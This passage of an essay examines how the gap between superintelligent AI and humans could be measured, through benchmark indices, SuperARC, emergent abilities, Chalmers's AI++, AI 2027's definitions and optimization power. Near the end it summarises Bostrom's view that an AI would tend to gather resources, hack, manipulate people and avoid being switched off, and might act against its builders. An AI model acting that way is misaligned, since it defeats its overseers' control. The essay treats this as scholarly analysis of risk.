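A general factor across models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many publicly available models are modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. Models have also improved at nearly everything over the years as companies made them larger and trained them on more text. This could make scores on different tests correlate even without a single underlying ability, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 12 because older children have more of both. A better test would compare models of similar size and date.

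Among the leading systems, differences between subjects can already reverse the order. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering:

| System | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software, so their order on the general index depends on the mix of benchmarks. The mix matters much less when comparing systems that are years apart, because the general factor is strong.

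Lewis thinks that humans and language models each have a general factor because the members of each group are built alike. He would expect much weaker correlations if people took the models' benchmarks or models took human IQ tests. If he is right, a single number can rank the members of each group well without providing a way to rank people against models.

### An ideal predictor as the standard

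SuperARC, which Hector Zenil and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, uses a mathematical norm instead of a human one. Like Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, it relies on shortest programs. For example, anyone who works out that 010101… comes from a program that repeats "01" can predict the next digit. Zenil and colleagues prove that, in general, better compression goes with better prediction. The ideal predictor would find the shortest program behind every sequence.

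In the test, AI systems get number sequences that range from very regular to nearly random, and must either continue each sequence or write a program that generates it. A program that merely lists the digits reproduces the sequence but scores very low because it uses no pattern. The testers can generate as many new sequences as they like, so a system can't easily succeed by remembering published answers.

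No computer can find the shortest program for every string, so Zenil's group uses an approximation. The group runs a huge number of tiny programs and records what each one prints. A string that many of them print probably has a short description. For longer strings, the group combines the results for short blocks.

In an early version of their study, which appeared in 2025, Zenil and colleagues found that the language models they tested did poorly and that newer model versions did not reliably beat older ones. They concluded that the models' progress came mainly from memorising more training data. Their own approximation did better than the models on short binary sequences.

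The last result is less impressive because the top-scoring method uses the same theory as the scoring. In effect, it looks up short strings in a table made for that purpose. It also can't prove a theorem or write a letter, so a scale that puts it at the top measures something much narrower than what people usually mean by intelligence. The choice of programming language matters most for short strings, because a translator from one language to another can be longer than the strings themselves. AI systems have also changed a great deal since early 2025, so low scores from that time are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

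SuperARC avoids one problem of human norms, because its standard stays the same however far machines get ahead of people. But we can't use a system's distance from an ideal predictor to work out how far it is from a person unless people take the same test. Even then, the result would apply only to finding patterns in sequences.

### Do abilities arrive in steps?

AI systems sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once. Suppose a system has to write an answer ten symbols long, every symbol has to be right, and mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per symbol multiplied by itself ten times:

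| Accuracy per symbol | Chance of ten correct in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per symbol rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of an entirely correct answer becomes more than five times as high. Someone who saw only whether whole answers were correct might think the system had suddenly learned the task.

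In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as abilities absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. They collected many examples, including arithmetic, where models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the scoring. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them strictly enough.

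This explains many of the jumps, but strict scores aren't always misleading. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so a system that gets 80% of digits right can't do the job. Gradual improvement in accuracy can therefore abruptly change what a system is useful for.

Long tasks work in the same way. If any mistake ruins a task, a system that gets 99% of its actions right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 actions. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 138 actions, so halving the rate of mistakes doubles the length of task it can complete. Lewis suggests that this compounding makes METR's longer tasks separate systems more sharply than its short ones. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

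Later studies found abrupt changes in performance that partial credit doesn't remove. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They reported that on some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when scores gave partial credit. But this threshold is a bend in the curve, and models just past it are still only slightly better than guessing.

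Rosie Zhao and colleagues came closer to finding a real step in 2025. For each model size, they trained many small models on artificial tasks, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the method and those that hadn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A company that trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had risen smoothly.

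Nobody knows whether there are such groups among systems above the human range. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points on the ECI, yet it solved two Erdős problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. That could reflect a break in ability, or ability could be continuous and the difficulty of the two problems could fall between the levels of the two systems. To find out, researchers would have to train many systems of about that ability and see whether any fell in between, which would be far too expensive at the size of today's leading models.

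## How can a gap of several levels between humans and a designed system be described?

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and pointed out that nobody would know what it could do. An IQ of 130 is informative because psychologists know how people with that score tend to do at school and at work, but they have no such records for 6,455. The AI might not have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve typical test questions and do little else.

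Bostrom doubted that a better general measure would help him much, because people would still have to work out what a superhuman score meant in practice. He described systems by what they can do instead. He listed six tasks that would give an AI influence over the world: improving its own intelligence, planning for distant goals, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. He said an AI has a "superpower" if it "sufficiently excels" at one of these tasks.

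This description needs no unit of intelligence, and researchers could test parts of it, for example by letting an AI attack a computer network built for the test. But "sufficiently" leaves open how good the AI has to be. A list of achievements is more definite. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Anyone who knows about software learns more from these two facts than from an IQ. Still, such a list covers only tasks that people have thought of, and it doesn't show how much more the system could do.

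An AI with one of Bostrom's superpowers may lack the others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay from 2018, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. It argues that an AI skilled only at planning might be poor at science or at manipulating people. A reader replied that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning, and that an AI could improve several of them at once. Nobody knows which view is true of future machines, so testers would have to check each of the six tasks separately.

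### As far above us as we are above a mouse

The gap can be described by comparing it with the gap between humans and other animals. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Bostrom similarly suggested thinking of a superintelligence as smart in the way an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

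AI+ requires only that levels of intelligence can be ordered, while AI++ also requires distances between them, because it compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse, and an order alone can't compare gaps that don't overlap. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives an example scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, but warns in capital letters that IQ doesn't really work this way.

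Let the rat stand in for Chalmers's mouse and Einstein for the most intelligent human. Suppose that the first machine scores 400, and that each machine designs another with twice its own score. We can then ask which machine is the first AI++ on this scale and on two others that put every mind in the same order:

| Scale | Rat | Einstein | AI++ begins at | First machine to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
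| Score | 10 | 200 | 390 | First, with a score of 400 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6, or a score of 4,000 | Fifth, with a score of 6,400 |
| 1 − 10 ÷ score | 0 | 0.95 | 1.9 | None |

The last scale never reaches 1, however high the score, so no machine can count as an AI++ on it. Chalmers acknowledged that for any measure on which his argument for AI++ succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore allowed only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

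Intuition probably rules out the last scale, on which no machine could be further above Einstein than Einstein is above the average person. But it doesn't settle whether AI++ begins at 390 or at 4,000. Until someone chooses a scale, no one can test whether a machine is an AI++, and the result would depend heavily on which scale they chose.

### Twice as far beyond the best human

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares the gap above the best human with a gap between humans, which should be easier to measure than the gap between a human and a mouse. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, follows a series of increasingly capable AI systems. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that matches the work of the best human in the field, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the superhuman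 one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and an automated version of the median researcher at a leading AI company.

The scenario uses similar wording. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage from it in which a system called Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human genius in AI research as that genius is beyond a typical researcher.

What "twice as far" means depends on the scale. Suppose the best researcher produces ten times as much as the median one, and leave speed and the number of copies aside. On a linear scale, the gap between them is 10 − 1 = 9 times the median's output. Twice that gap is 18, so the machine produces 10 + 18 = 28 times as much as the median researcher. On a logarithmic scale, the best researcher is one factor of ten above the median. The machine is two more factors of ten above the best researcher, so it produces 1,000 times as much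 as the median. The two answers differ even more if the best researcher's lead is larger:

| Best researcher's output, with the median as 1 | Machine's output on a linear scale | Machine's output on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 298 | 1 million |

The definition also depends on whom we count as typical. In chess, a player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. If we take 2500 as the rating of a typical grandmaster, a machine twice as far above Carlsen as he is above that grandmaster would need a rating of 2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646. Stockfish's rating is just above that, at about 3650. If we compare Carlsen with an average club player rated 1500, the machine would need 5646, which is far above any engine's rating.

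Once researchers had settled both questions, they could test a definition of this kind. A company could, for instance, measure output by how long a team takes to reach a fixed result with a fixed amount of computing. If the machine produced 28 times as much as the median researcher, the company would know how far ahead it was in output, but not how far ahead it was in intelligence, whatever scale was used.

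AI 2027 defines superintelligence in general as a system "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task", without giving a numerical factor. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a system to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so one with a few weaknesses can qualify. Both definitions compare systems with humans separately on each task, so they need no common scale. But neither specifies how much better a system must be, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that vague concepts of this kind lead to claims that nobody can refute.

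### An explosion without a general measure

Chalmers introduced AI++ to examine I. J. Good's argument that machines would design ever better machines. Because some people deny that intelligence is a single thing, he also restated the argument with two more specific abilities, G and H, in place of intelligence.

G is an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If one system is better than another at programming by some factor, the best programmer it could build must be better than the best one the other could build by at least the same factor. H is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. H doesn't have to grow in proportion to G, but any given level of H must always be reachable by increasing G enough. If we can build a system with more of G than we have, and nothing prevents that system and its successors from using their abilities,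 G will grow without limit and H will grow with it.

If each generation is 10% better at programming than the one before, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as good as the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind to such growth. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, programming ability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

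This version of the argument no longer requires a single dimension for all mental abilities, but it still requires distances, because a factor such as 1.1 means nothing on an ordinal scale. Suppose programmers can score at most 100 points on some test, and successive machines score 90, 99 and 99.9. If we define G as 10 divided by the number of points still missing, G explodes from 1 to 10 to 100, even though the last machine scores only about a tenth higher than the first.

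We can use H to judge whether such an explosion matters. If H is the ability to solve certain named problems, we can check whether the machine with 99.9 points solves any that the machine with 90 points can't. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely different abilities will correlate in machines. He finds it more plausible that design ability will lead to scientific progress than to happiness.

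### Ten years of work by an entire field

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence by the human effort needed to match it. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single task with the technology available in 2010. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of human work. The system should also need less time than the experts, perhaps a tenth as much or less.

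The 2010 date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a date, people could match any superintelligence by building one and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues think that 2010 technology would not be enough for that. They set the bar at a group about as large as a specialised research field or a big company. A single AI system may consist of millions of copies, and with a bar this high they don't have to decide whether to compare it with one person or many. Muehlhauser (2012) sets the bar higher still, at systems that far surpass humanity as a whole.

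This definition measures in years of work, so it doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. But adding people helps more with some tasks than with others. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Genewein and colleagues therefore count the best result the group could achieve, whether it comes from one member or from a team. A superintelligence under this definition may be only slightly better than the best individual at a task that people can't divide up, but enormously better than any individual at designing a new aircraft.

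Nobody could assemble such a group for a test, but some comparisons can be made with past research. By 2010, biologists had been trying for decades to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. In 2020 the program AlphaFold did this accurately for most of the proteins in a blind test. It had surpassed an entire field at one task, but Genewein and colleagues don't count it as superintelligent because it works in only one domain. To show that a system met their definition, testers would need many such cases from very different fields. They would also have to judge what the experts could have done with more people or better coordination.

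Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system would be superintelligent if it did almost as well alone as with a large group of humans. This standard could be much harder to meet, because people might improve on even a very capable AI by working with it. They decided against the definition partly because it could mislead readers. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

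Human obsolescence is easier to test than their main definition, since researchers can compare an AI working alone with the same AI working with people. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters, so people clearly still had something to add. Engines have improved so much since then that a human partner probably adds little to the best of them. The test can show when people stop helping, but not how far a system has gone beyond that point, so Stockfish and an engine hundreds of rating points stronger could both pass it.

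A definition can also describe something that nobody will ever build. In a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone can define those powers and would recognise them, but that this doesn't make them physically possible. He is right that a definition doesn't show what machines can do, but his comparison is less convincing for single tasks, since chess engines already play far better than any human.

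### Predicting the win but not the moves

Early in his career, the novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about a person with superhuman intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. To work out everything such a character would think of, an author would have to be just as intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used this to explain what we can know about a better mind. Suppose a beginner plays chess against Kasparov. If the beginner could predict every move Kasparov would make, the beginner could make those moves and play as well as Kasparov. So a much weaker player can't predict every move, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Believing that Kasparov is very good at chess means expecting the game to end in a position where he has won, without knowing which one.

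A chess player who chooses moves by rolling dice is harder to predict than Kasparov, but loses. A superior mind is therefore one that we can expect to succeed even though its actions surprise us. This is easy to test in games, and the test doesn't require measuring the gap between the players. It also doesn't show how large the gap is, because a beginner would expect to lose to an ordinary grandmaster as surely as to Stockfish.

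We can roughly rank gaps by when a person understands a stronger player's move. The person may foresee the move, see its point once it is played, see its point only after the game, or never see it. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that commentators first thought might be a mistake and that professionals later admired. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. If experts still couldn't explain a machine's winning moves after years of study, the gap would be wider than it was in that game. However, the ranking would depend on which experts took part and how good their explanations had to be.

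Predicting a win also requires knowing what counts as winning. The beginner knows that Kasparov wants checkmate, but we might not know what an AI is trying to achieve. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict an AI's goals. If the designers succeed in giving the AI a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copy the AI from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. And almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, improve its technology and avoid being switched off, so we can expect it to do these things even if we don't know its final goal.

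Bostrom stresses that this doesn't make the AI's behaviour easy to predict. It might acquire resources in ways that would never occur to us, perhaps using physics we haven't discovered. A very intelligent AI might also notice reasons for acting that we have overlooked, so that even its intermediate aims would surprise us.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on results without looking at the mind that produced them. He called it optimization power. We list all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

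optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a gardener can plant a flower bed in 1,024 ways, and wants as many flowers as possible:

| Gardener's plan, ranked by number of flowers | Share of plans at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 512th best | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 16th best | 1 in 64 | 6 |
| Best | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |

Each extra bit halves the size of the group the result belongs to. If people reached 6 bits on some task and a machine reached 26, the machine's result would be in a group about a million times smaller. The calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the best plan yields one more flower than the second best or a thousand more. Unlike most descriptions of a gap, it gives a number without requiring an interval scale of either intelligence or success.

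The number depends instead on how we list the outcomes. Suppose the 1,008 poorer plans each leave a bare patch where the gardener can put a bench in any of 16 positions, while the best 16 plans leave no room for one. If we count each position as a separate outcome, there are 16,144 outcomes, of which 16 are still at least as good as the 16th best plan. The same plan now scores about 10 bits instead of 6.

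Blind search can also produce bits. Trying a thousand random plans from a very long list and keeping the best will usually yield about 10 bits, and trying a million will yield about 20. A machine a thousand times as fast can therefore gain 10 bits without a better search method. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed judging intelligence by optimization power relative to the resources an agent uses. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure does not account for resources.

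Optimization power has a maximum on any task with a best outcome. For a salesman who has to visit 25 towns, finding the shortest of the 3.1 × 10²³ possible routes represents 78 bits of optimization power, and a mind far above ours could do no better. On more open tasks, the possible outcomes are hard to count. An engineer can compare two engines by the fuel they burn, but nobody knows what share of all possible engines would burn less. Researchers can therefore calculate optimization power for puzzles and games with a known list of outcomes, but can only guess at it for most of the work that makes people interested in superintelligence.

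Bits from different tasks don't add up to a level of intelligence either. A ten-bit result in gardening and a ten-bit result in diplomacy are equally rare, each on its own list, but we have no reason to think they require equal intelligence.

### Should the comparison be with people and their tools?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a future AI should be compared with people who have knowledge, institutions and tools, including other AI systems, rather than with an unaided human mind. In their view, modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who lived before farming, since modern humans can change the planet's climate, and this difference comes from those same resources rather than from better brains.

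Narayanan and Kapoor also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. An AI needs access to money, machines or people before it can do much, and society can restrict that access however intelligent the AI is.

Genewein and colleagues accept that tools make people more capable, but they count only the tools available at a fixed date. If people could use any existing AI, each new AI would raise the human standard, and the comparison would no longer show how far machines have come. Chalmers similarly sets the standard at present-day humans and counts a person whose mind has been extended by technology as artificial. These choices suit comparisons between minds, but judging whether a hostile AI could defeat a modern army requires counting the army's tools.

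Another reply is that an AI can use most of our tools too. If a person and an AI both get Stockfish, the gap between them in chess almost disappears, but if they both get the same laboratory, any gap in choosing good experiments remains. How much a tool narrows the gap therefore depends on how much of the thinking it does.

The comparison is less reassuring when the tool is a superhuman AI, because people with such a tool are powerful only as long as it does what they want. Bostrom argues that the power lies first of all in the system, which might act against the people who built it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people would also have other AI systems to keep it in check, but the outcome would then depend on whether those systems are reliable.

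Intelligence and power can also change separately. If a company gives an AI access to its bank account, the AI becomes more powerful without becoming more intelligent. The companion site to If Anyone Builds It accepts that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, but points out that human intelligence, despite its limits, took us to the Moon. Narayanan and Kapoor would credit much of that achievement to culture and tools. Bostrom sees the two explanations as compatible, since he thinks our slightly better brains allowed culture to accumulate.

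Part of the disagreement can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Researchers can check this by having both forecast the same elections and comparing their accuracy. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

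If the best human teams already forecast elections almost as well as possible, a machine several levels above us would do hardly better. Its lead would be small because elections depend partly on chance, so we could learn very little about the machine from it. The machine might still be far better than people at designing drugs or writing software, where people are probably much further from the best possible result.
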